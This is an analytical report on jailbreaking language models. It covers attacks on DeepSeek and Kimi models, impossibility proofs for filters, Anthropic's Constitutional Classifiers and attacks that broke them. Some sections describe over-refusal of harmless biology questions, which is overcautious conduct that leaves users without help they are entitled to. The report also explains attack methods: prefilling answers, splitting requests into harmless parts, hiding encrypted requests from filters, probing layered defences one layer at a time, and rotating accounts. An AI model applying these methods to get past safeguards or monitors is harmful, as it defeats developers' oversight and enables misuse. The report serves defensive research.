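| Supplying the opening of the answer | Both of these and the start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

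The public jailbreak had been on social media since the earlier model, so DeepSeek could have found it as easily as anyone else. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The model's good result on the MLCommons benchmark therefore did not show how well it would resist an attacker who picks the right technique.

In November 2026, FAR.AI published a similar result for Moonshot's newest model. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they began its answer with the same short text each time. In 2024, Qi and colleagues had already described this weakness and a way to reduce it.

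Kimi K3.1 Pro wasn't a weak model either. It scored 65.7% on a coding test where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Its ability didn't protect it from a fixed piece of text, so Panfilov and colleagues' formula can't be a complete explanation.

The public DeepSeek jailbreak is most likely the result of neglect, although outsiders can't tell whether the company ignored the problem or tried to fix it and failed. FAR.AI reported that every weakness it found in its July tests of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was to a known type of attack for which a defence already existed. It said the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. Other developers could stop most low-effort attackers by copying that work, but they would still be exposed to new attacks, as the best-defended companies are.

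### Why would a developer leave a known hole open?

A developer pays for its own safeguards and loses customers when those safeguards block too much, while most of the harm from a jailbreak falls on other people. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* shows this commercial pressure. The company, which sells access to the model, advertises that a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused none of 840 security tasks and cost half as much per success as the highest-scoring model in the test. This offer also appeals to honest customers, because the tasks used real software vulnerabilities, which legitimate security teams need to study.

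Attackers can choose among models, which further weakens each developer's incentive to add safeguards. If one company raises the cost of jailbreaking its model from $300 to $14,000, an attacker can switch to one that costs $58 to jailbreak. The company has paid for the safeguards and annoyed some users, but may have prevented little harm. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the others to act. FAR.AI proposes a shared minimum standard, which governments could require of the models they buy.

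However, a company has a strong commercial reason to invest in safeguards, whatever its competitors do, if it expects government action over a jailbreak to force a model's withdrawal. Anthropic had to withdraw its new model for nearly three weeks when the US government acted on the reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

### Open weights

Developers of open-weight models have less reason to invest in safeguards, because users can remove them. Panfilov and colleagues removed them by fine-tuning on about 1,500 harmful examples. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reported that fine-tuning also worked on closed models, including GPT-4o, through their developers' paid fine-tuning services, even though those services restricted the training data. Those models are now out of date. A company can tighten or close its fine-tuning service, but nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded.

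A company that hosts a model can defend it against jailbreaks by putting a classifier in front of it, stopping users from writing the opening of its answers, and replacing it with a better version. Someone running their own copy can avoid all three measures. People can already download Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* from the website Hugging Face, so existing copies will keep the weakness that FAR.AI found, even if Moonshot fixes the next version.

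Open models can also help people attack closed ones. A company can ban someone who uses its model to write jailbreaks, but it can't do this when the model has been downloaded. In the *Claudini* tests, attacks produced by the open model Kimi K2.6 had a 92% success rate against the smaller version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 84% for attacks produced by Claude Opus 4.6.

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. Moonshot similarly removed cyber-related material from the data and exercises used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). FAR.AI still got the model to comply with requests about cyberattacks. This doesn't show whether removing the material worked, because a model that complies may still lack the skill to help.

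Moonshot argues that open weights also help defenders, because more organisations can check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is a real benefit, and a company with confidential code may prefer a model it can run on its own computers. But these checks require a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities, and Moonshot says it reduced that ability.

### What the defender controls

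A company that hosts its own model can see what users send, limit how much they send and close their accounts. Most laboratory tests leave out these advantages. An attacker with an ambitious plan may need more than one harmful answer. Suppose a weapons project needs 100 harmful answers and each carries an independent 1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The attacker then has a 63% chance of losing the account before finishing. Several layers of defence also reverse the second asymmetry, because the defender needs only one of them to stop the attack.

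Rate limits help most against attacks that need many tries. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to test four models, and a company might well notice one customer doing the same. But limits do little against a public jailbreak that works the first time. They also wouldn't have stopped most of Nasr and colleagues' successful searches on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which typically took fewer than 50 queries.

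After an attack, the developer can use logs and updates to respond. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that its tests led OpenAI and Google to make fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Tensor Trust players who changed their defence after a breach also benefited from this chance to respond.

Developers can use automated attack search too, and they have better access to closed models than outsiders do. The methods in *Claudini* need the target's weights, so only the developer, or someone it trusts, can run them directly on a closed model. *Claudini* recommends this kind of search as the minimum test for any new defence. It would be much harder to pass than a few published attacks run unchanged, and designers could no longer say that adaptive testing takes too much skilled labour.

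A developer that searches for attacks before release still needs a fix that holds when someone else searches again. Kim and colleagues trained models to resist the strings that one search had found, but a new search broke them again. Panfilov and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Howe and colleagues, which concluded that attackers gain more from extra computation than defenders gain from using it for adversarial training.

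## Is a complete defence provably impossible?

A filter that blocks every message stops every jailbreak, so a complete defence is possible if the system doesn't have to be useful. A proof of impossibility therefore has to require that the system stays useful, or restrict the defence in some other way. Several such proofs published since 2023 show that certain kinds of defence can't be perfect, though some of the arguments have gaps. None shows that every useful model can be jailbroken with resources an attacker could have.

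### A small harmful component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

Here P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, and P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good components. The weight α is the bad component's share before any prompt. Wolf and colleagues assume that safety training makes α small but not zero.

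A prompt changes the shares. The model continues whatever text it is given, so its answer depends on which component was more likely to have produced that text. By Bayes' rule, the bad component's share after a prompt s is

α·P₋(s) / [α·P₋(s) + (1 − α)·P₊(s)]

If each sentence of the prompt is 20 times as likely under the bad component as under the good one, each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by 20.

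| Sentences in the prompt | Bad component's share if α is one in a million | If α is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.00004% |
| 4 | 13.8% | 0.016% |
| 6 | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| 8 | Over 99.99% | 96.2% |

Making the bad component a thousand times rarer costs the attacker only two or three more sentences. Wolf and colleagues prove this in general. They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, and its length in sentences is

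(1/β)·[log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

where β is the average amount by which each sentence raises the logarithm of the odds. In the example β is log 20, or about 3. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 5.8 sentences when α is one in a million and 8.1 when it is one in a billion.

Wolf and colleagues also estimated these quantities for Llama 2, which is now obsolete. For two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, they put α between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they trained a copy of the 13-billion-parameter chat model to misbehave and took their prompts from its output. About three sentences of that output were enough to make the original model misbehave. They also found that β was about five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the version without that training. They conjecture that safety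 training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which would make it easier to bring out.

The proof requires a component that keeps behaving badly after any prompt, and a small chance of bad behaviour is not enough. For example, suppose a model gives a harmful reply one time in a million, at random, whatever the conversation. No prompt can raise that probability. The model produces ten harmful replies in a row with probability 10⁻⁶⁰, and longer runs are rarer still, so no persistently bad component can have a fixed share α. An attacker could still get a harmful reply by asking about a million times, but the theorem describes a different weakness.

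The theorem only partly matches real jailbreaks. Role-play attacks do seem to work by making a badly behaved character the most likely author of the next line. But the theorem concerns a score for the model's next sentence, while an attacker who wants help with a weapon needs a long and correct answer. It also covers only the model itself, not a system in which a separate classifier reads the conversation.

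In the theory, conversations are also harder for the attacker, because each refusal makes the good component more likely and the attacker needs extra text to compensate. But in Li and colleagues' tests, most of the human red teamers' successful jailbreaks took several turns. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives a length of text that is sufficient for an attack, but the theorem doesn't help explain why conversations worked so well.

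### Judging an answer by its meaning

A filter can block a list of words or try to judge what a text means. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments that a filter that judges meaning can't be perfect.

The first uses Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it behaves that way. So no filter can correctly identify all malicious code by its behaviour without ever misjudging a harmless program. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter can block all malicious code if it blocks every program it can't verify, but it will then refuse some harmless ones.

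Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a user and a model share a code g that turns any text into another and can be reversed. If a text x is forbidden, then its coded version g(x) should be forbidden too, because the user can decode it. Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to length n and P the set that the filter permits. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if the model can apply any such code, and the filter doesn't know which one the user has, then

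P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

The filter must forbid everything or permit everything. Suppose it permits some texts and forbids others. Some code turns a forbidden text into a permitted one, so the permitted text might be an encoded version of the forbidden one. A filter that sees only the output can't rule this out, so it would have to forbid the permitted text as well.

This is a very demanding standard. A code could use "The weather is fine" to stand for a complete nerve agent recipe, but a user who has that codebook already has the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that a real attacker needs a code that works without the attacker knowing the answer in advance, such as encryption. A developer can block encrypted text by refusing to release anything the filter can't read. Subtler codes could hide an answer in readable text, but the model needs instructions for using them, and a filter that reads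 the prompt may notice those instructions. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their result on output filtering doesn't cover filters that see both the prompt and the response, as Anthropic's classifiers do.

The third argument is closest to what attackers actually do. A harmful whole can consist of harmless parts:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where w is the forbidden text, the e's are permitted pieces and S is the way they fit together. Ransomware, for example, contains functions that all have ordinary uses, and a user could request them in separate conversations. A filter that examines one conversation at a time never sees the whole. In an extreme version, a model that may give only two different answers could still leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. A page of 3,000 characters at 8 bits each would take 24,000 questions, and every question would have to refer to the forbidden text, which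 gives an input filter and an account monitor plenty to notice.

The attacker also has to know S. A model that prints the alphabet has in a sense supplied every piece of every forbidden document, but only someone who already knows the document can put the letters in order. Splitting a request is therefore most useful to people with some expertise, who know which pieces they lack. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring, which don't depend on judging each text correctly.

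### Hiding a request from a faster filter

Commercial filters have to run faster and use less compute than the model they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use this difference to construct harmful prompts that no fast filter can recognise. Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation that extra machines can't speed up.

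Ronald Rivest and colleagues designed the best-known version in 1996. The sender multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, then picks a number r and locks the message with the key

r^(2^t) mod n

which is the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Someone who knows only n and r has to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on t times. Each step needs the result of the one before. The sender has a shortcut, which is to replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

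If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77. Squaring 2 ten times, and taking the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 16. The sender can skip the ten squarings by dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and computing 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long and far more squarings.

Ball and colleagues hide such a puzzle, along with an encrypted harmful request, in a prompt that reads normally. A language model writes by choosing at random among likely words, and a program can use the encrypted message in place of the random numbers. When two words are equally likely, for example, the choice between them can carry one bit. Encrypted data looks random, so the prompt looks like any other. They then describe a model that recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

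Call the source of harmless prompts G and the source of disguised ones G′. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for every filter F that runs much faster than this model,

Pr[F accepts a prompt from G′] ≈ Pr[F accepts a prompt from G]

A filter that lets through 99% of the harmless prompts therefore also lets through about 99% of the disguised ones.

The theorem proves that no fast prompt filter can protect some models, but not that any model in use is one of them. An ordinary chatbot doesn't search a user's choice of words for encrypted instructions. An attacker could tell it to, but then the prompt would contain the decoding instructions and no longer look innocent. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, as when a thief stole more than $60 million in 2016 through a seemingly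 theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum network. That is a good reason to look for practical versions of this attack, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

The argument assumes that outsiders can't factor n quickly, because anyone who could would be able to take the sender's shortcut. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had commented by the end of the month, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose blog post started much of the talk, wrote that the result he had specific information about "will not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems". America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft page that tracks the claims, listed no published factoring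 method as of November 28.

The published advances are smaller. In September, an engineer used Claude to adapt existing software and factor an 896-bit number, which took about 30 GPU-years of computation (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. So the assumption stands for now, although nobody has proved it, and someone might find a faster way to do the squarings without factoring n. A large quantum computer would also break this kind of puzzle. Ball and colleagues point to newer puzzles that may resist quantum attacks, and discuss extending their proof to puzzles in general. Breaking a puzzle would only remove this proof, and wouldn't show that fast filters work.

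Ball and colleagues' second set of theorems covers stronger filters. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter that runs in a realistic time can recognise the messages between them, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. Such a model has a back door, which is a concern for a company that buys a model from someone it doesn't trust, but jailbreakers normally don't have a back door to use.

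Ball and colleagues also prove that some harmful *outputs* are impossible to detect efficiently. In their proof, an answer counts as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle whose solution is harmful, and solving the puzzle takes far longer than any practical filter can run. This may describe a business plan whose bad effects nobody can foresee, but it fits a jailbreak badly, because the attacker has to be able to use the answer. They say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

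### Arguments from statistics, logic and limited queries

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) use a definition of a jailbreak close to the ordinary one. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a particular weapon, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query. The model gives each possible answer to a prompt with some probability, and a jailbreak succeeds if the probabilities of the harmful answers add up to at least a threshold p. The paper assumes that harmful answers remain possible after safety training, and that the attacker can shift the probabilities by a distance of up to ε towards harmful answers.

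For a model drawn at random from those that training might produce, the chance that a jailbreak exists is at least

1 − γₛ·(1 − Φ(a))

The term 1 − Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, is an upper bound on the share of the space of possible models that lies too deep in the safe zone for the attacker to reach the harmful zone from there. It shrinks as ε grows and as harmful answers increasingly outnumber safe ones. The factor γₛ measures how densely training concentrates models in that region, compared with spreading them evenly.

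Suppose 1 − Φ(a) is one in a million. If training makes the region 1,000 times denser than an even spread, at least 99.9% of models can be jailbroken. If training makes it a million times denser, that minimum falls to zero. Safety training is meant to increase this density, so the theorem amounts to saying that jailbreaks exist unless training makes the model safe enough. Su and colleagues describe it in much the same way, although they title the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable". The proof also assumes the size of ε, and doesn't show that rewording a prompt can move a real model that far.

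Their analysis suggested changing safety training so that it no longer keeps the model close to its old answers on harmful prompts. This helped slightly, lowering average attack success on HarmBench from 42.0% with the standard method to 37.0%.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. He concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any set of guardrails. In symbols, for every checker C there is a true statement T such that

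C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every proof p

The statement T in his proof is "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. Suppose the checker could prove T for some x when n is large. A short program could then search through all proofs, find this one and print x. Writing down n = 1,000,000 takes only about 20 bits, so the search program would be much shorter than n bits. This contradicts T, so the checker can't prove T.

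This argument is sound, but T is about how long a program must be to print the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether the filter blocks it. A filter that blocks every message blocks x too, even though nobody can prove how short a program that prints x could be. Vassilev's conclusion about guardrails therefore doesn't follow from his theorem. His advice to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the rules is reasonable without the theorem.

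The newest of these arguments has a similar gap. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without making any of them impossible. They then consider filters that may query the model at most q times per prompt, for example by sampling q answers. They state that for every such filter F the rate of harmful answers, ρ(F), satisfies

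ρ(F) ≥ c_q > 0

The claim is false as worded, because a filter that always refuses has a harmful rate of zero and needs no queries. Even if the filter must stay useful, limiting its queries to the model doesn't limit how well it recognises harm. A filter that judged harm perfectly could sample one answer and refuse if it was harmful. The appendix only sketches its proofs, which avoid this problem by defining harm through a hidden feature that an efficient filter can't compute, or can't learn from so few queries.

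Dutt and colleagues also tested several filters with between 1 and 64 queries. The simplest filter sampled several answers and returned the one that looked least risky. With this filter, the share of answers judged harmful for a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. The rate was still falling between 16 and 64 queries, although they describe it as a plateau above zero. The filters relied on keywords and similarly crude signals, and the researchers also used keywords to decide which answers counted as harmful, so the remaining harm may reflect weak filters or inaccurate scoring. They say they are not claiming that alignment is impossible.

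### Which defences do the theorems leave open?

None of these proofs establishes how much work an attack takes. Someone who tries every possible 128-bit encryption key is certain to find the right one, but encryption is still useful because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ keys to try. Wolf and colleagues come closest because they bound the length of the prompt, but even a short prompt can be hard to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. Wolf and colleagues found their prompts by retraining a copy of the model, which an attacker can't do with a closed model. Researchers have to measure how much work an attack takes by attacking real systems.

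A developer can also use a stronger filter. Ball and colleagues' main theorem no longer applies if the filter has as much computing time as the model, because the filter can then solve the puzzle too. They object that anyone with such a filter might as well use it in place of the untrusted model. The objection is fair if the model comes from an outside supplier, but a company can sensibly run its own model a second time to check the request or the answer. This would roughly double the cost, which may be acceptable for the few conversations that a cheaper filter has flagged.

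Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024), in *Jailbreak Paradox*, argue that a weaker model can't detect every jailbreak of a stronger one. Even an equally powerful model may miss some. When they tested three jailbreaks translated into Tamil, GPT-4o correctly judged all six answers from two weaker models but only one of its own three. Three jailbreaks are too few to settle much, and GPT-4o is obsolete. Their proof also doesn't account for filters that refuse whatever they can't understand. A filter that can't process Tamil can block everything written in it, which is safe but unfair to Tamil speakers.

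Ball and colleagues' theorems cover only filters outside the model. The model in their main proof has to decrypt the harmful request before it can follow it, so a monitor that reads the model's internal activity might detect the request at that point. Attackers with access to a model's weights have evaded such monitors by searching for weaknesses in particular detectors, but no theorem guarantees that this search will always succeed.

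Another way to avoid these impossibility proofs is to keep harmful knowledge out of the model. Su and colleagues assume that harmful answers survive safety training, and Dutt and colleagues make a similar assumption. Models trained without the relevant documents, like O'Brien and colleagues' biology models, don't meet this assumption in any useful sense. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so even these models could print a correct recipe by luck. But if each of 50 crucial tokens has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming out right, the chance of getting them all right is 10⁻²⁵⁰. A proof that needs only a probability above zero applies equally to this model and to one that has learned the recipe and usually refuses to give it.

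### Do the theorems explain the observed failures?

Impossibility proofs mostly don't explain why defences keep being broken. An old public jailbreak broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a few fixed words broke Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the attack on JBShield exploited a flaw in its detection rule. None of these attacks required hiding a puzzle in a prompt or exploiting an undecidable problem, and the defences failed well short of any theoretical limit.

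Two of the arguments resemble real attacks. Attackers supply the opening of an answer to make a harmful continuation likely, much as Wolf and colleagues describe. They also split requests into harmless-looking parts, as Glukhov and colleagues predicted. But the Glukhov paper's theorem about coded outputs is a poor guide to which attacks work best, since encoding was among the weaker attacks in the MLCommons benchmark.

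The theorems also can't explain why some models are much harder to jailbreak than others. Their assumptions fit Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 about equally well, yet by FAR.AI's estimates, finding a universal jailbreak would probably cost over 200 times as much for Claude Fable 5 as for Grok 4.5. That gap must come from how their developers built and defended them.

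## Which defences have held up longest, and why?

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers probably have the best record of any jailbreak defence that outsiders have attacked at length. They screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the first few thousand hours of attacks, people found one universal jailbreak. Testers have found more since, and an automated attack has also broken the first version. Even so, most academic defences did much worse once attackers adapted to them.

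### From written rules to filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the first version. The developers started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not get help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden ones include obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of permitted topics, the classifiers would block too many harmless questions.

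Next, a language model that hasn't been trained to refuse writes requests in every category and answers to them. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples and wrap them in known jailbreak techniques. Another model generates further attacks from descriptions of such techniques. Anthropic also adds harmless text from contractors. Because most of the training data is synthetic, the company can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples.

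The developers then train two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and blocks harmful requests, including attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate crosses a threshold. This lets users watch the answer appear, but the system can't take back text it has already shown, so the classifier has to catch harmful answers early.

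### What the first tests found

Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for finding security flaws), to invite 405 people to attack a prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent at least 3,000 hours trying, and probably about 4,700.

No red teamer got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none got more than six with about the same detail as that model. They did breach the defence by extracting some harmful information, but they didn't find a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced one report of an apparent complete success to a software error that had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the response.

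This prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues trained a more practical version. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The 3,000-hour test used only the prototype, so it can't show that the practical version would have withstood the same attackers.

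Anthropic challenged the public to break its classifiers, and participants found one universal jailbreak. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports over 3,700 hours of human attempts to break the classifiers, with one fully successful attack.

### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking material so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, which then looked harmless to a classifier that processed answers without the questions.

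Such disguises make the model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried two of these attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered graduate-level science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They still saw a risk, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

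The remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question. A coded answer is much easier to recognise next to the instructions for the code. But this classifier was a larger model than the old output filter, and the system cost 50% more to run.

To save compute, the developers added a simpler classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. About 10% of traffic was passed on. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more computing time but doesn't refuse anyone, so the developers can make the simpler classifier very sensitive.

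They then replaced the cheap classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that reads the protected model's internal state:

probability of harm at token t = σ(W·aₜ + b)

Here aₜ is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at token t, W and b are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes aₜ to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

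Two changes to the training made the probe more accurate. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word wouldn't get a conversation flagged. They also made training concentrate on the tokens where the probe's harm scores were highest. This helps because the training label applies to the whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may begin with the same words as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards rating that shared opening 50% likely to be harmful, although nothing in it is harmful.

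In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. This combination stopped more attacks than a pair of separate classifiers did, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's.

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

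| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

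Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours testing the final design. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak that drew answers to all eight questions at half the detail.

The new design uses far less computation, but the headline figures need careful reading. The 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, the design that uses the most computation. Relative to the first design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic also compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop in refusals therefore came from something other than the new architecture, such as better training or a different threshold.

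The evidence that the final design is cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks. If discoveries were independent, testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

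Bounty hunters may also miss jailbreaks that better-equipped attackers can find. None of them found a jailbreak that got answers to every question from the third design in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A refusal rate averaged over all traffic is also a poor measure of the effect on the people most affected, since most users never ask about pathogens. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports how often models answered harmless biology questions, some of them close to the boundary. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of them in October 2026 and 57% in early November, which suggests that Anthropic had relaxed some restriction. Some of the refusals may have come from the model's own safety training, but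 a biologist would find the model restrictive either way.

### An automated break for a few hundred dollars

In February 2026 UK AISI reported that it had broken the first version of Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5 with a fully automated attack that needed only black-box access.

| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score on harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | About $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with better prompting |
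| GPT-5's input filter | 800,000 | About $210 | 75.6% |

The scores measure how many of the expected technical details the answers contained. Without the attack, the score against Anthropic's system was 0%. The resulting jailbreaks also worked on questions the search hadn't used, so they were universal.

A criminal would have to spend far more than a few hundred dollars. UK AISI took months to develop the attack and withheld some of the details. Even with UK AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. Anthropic had designed the classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets.

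The institute's accounts were also exempt from bans. If a company closed each account after 100 blocked requests and blocked half of the 660,000 queries, the attacker would go through 3,300 accounts and would have to keep the company from linking them. UK AISI advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a filter that judges each conversation separately can't detect that hundreds of thousands of them belong to the same search. It doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added protections against this attack.

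### Do layers multiply protection?

Developers often describe layered defences as slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. If three layers each miss 1% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, only one attack in a million gets through:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

This figure is too optimistic because real layers tend to miss some of the same attacks, as benchmarks of combined filters have shown. It also applies only if the attacker has to beat all three layers at once.

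Suppose instead that the attacker can tell which layer blocked each attempt, and can keep the part of the attack that beat the previous one. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of beating each layer on a single try, the expected number of tries is

all at once: 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃) = 1,000,000
one at a time: 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ = 300

For the second attacker, the numbers of tries needed to beat each layer are added together instead of multiplied. With a fourth layer of the same quality, this attacker would need 100 more tries, while the first attacker would need 100 million in total.

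In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) put layered input and output filters around a small open model and attacked the system with requests for seriously harmful information. Standard attacks succeeded 0% of the time, but an attack designed for layered defences succeeded 71% of the time. The researchers favoured the defence by letting it refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial product could.

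The layers still gave some protection, because even this attack did worse than a standard one against the model without filters. Its success rate also fell to 33% when the attackers developed their method on a substitute system and couldn't see which layer had blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend that developers make refusals from every layer look the same. They also suggest running all the layers even after one has flagged a request, since a quick refusal can reveal that an early layer blocked it. At the time, Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 showed which component had blocked a request, and attackers could work it out for GPT-5.

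The researchers tested filters much smaller than commercial ones, so their 71% success rate is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed on Claude or ChatGPT. But they also found vulnerabilities in Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time.

One layer can also cover for an accidental failure in another, a benefit this arithmetic leaves out. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's model that, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused such requests in the same situation. Every version with the full set of safeguards refused them throughout. If SecureBio had tested only the classifiers, OpenAI might not have learned that the layer underneath had failed. OpenAI supplied a corrected version after SecureBio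 reported the problem.

### Measuring the cost of a break

Since testers can break nearly every defence eventually, the time or money they need may be a better measure of a defence than whether they succeed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one on the later model took more than seven hours and a new technique.

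That is a roughly 40-fold increase, but seven hours is still less than a day's work for an expert. The increase also comes from a single pair of models in one of the most heavily defended subjects. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and progress was much slower for other kinds of misuse and for open-weight models. In a related competition, a model's general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

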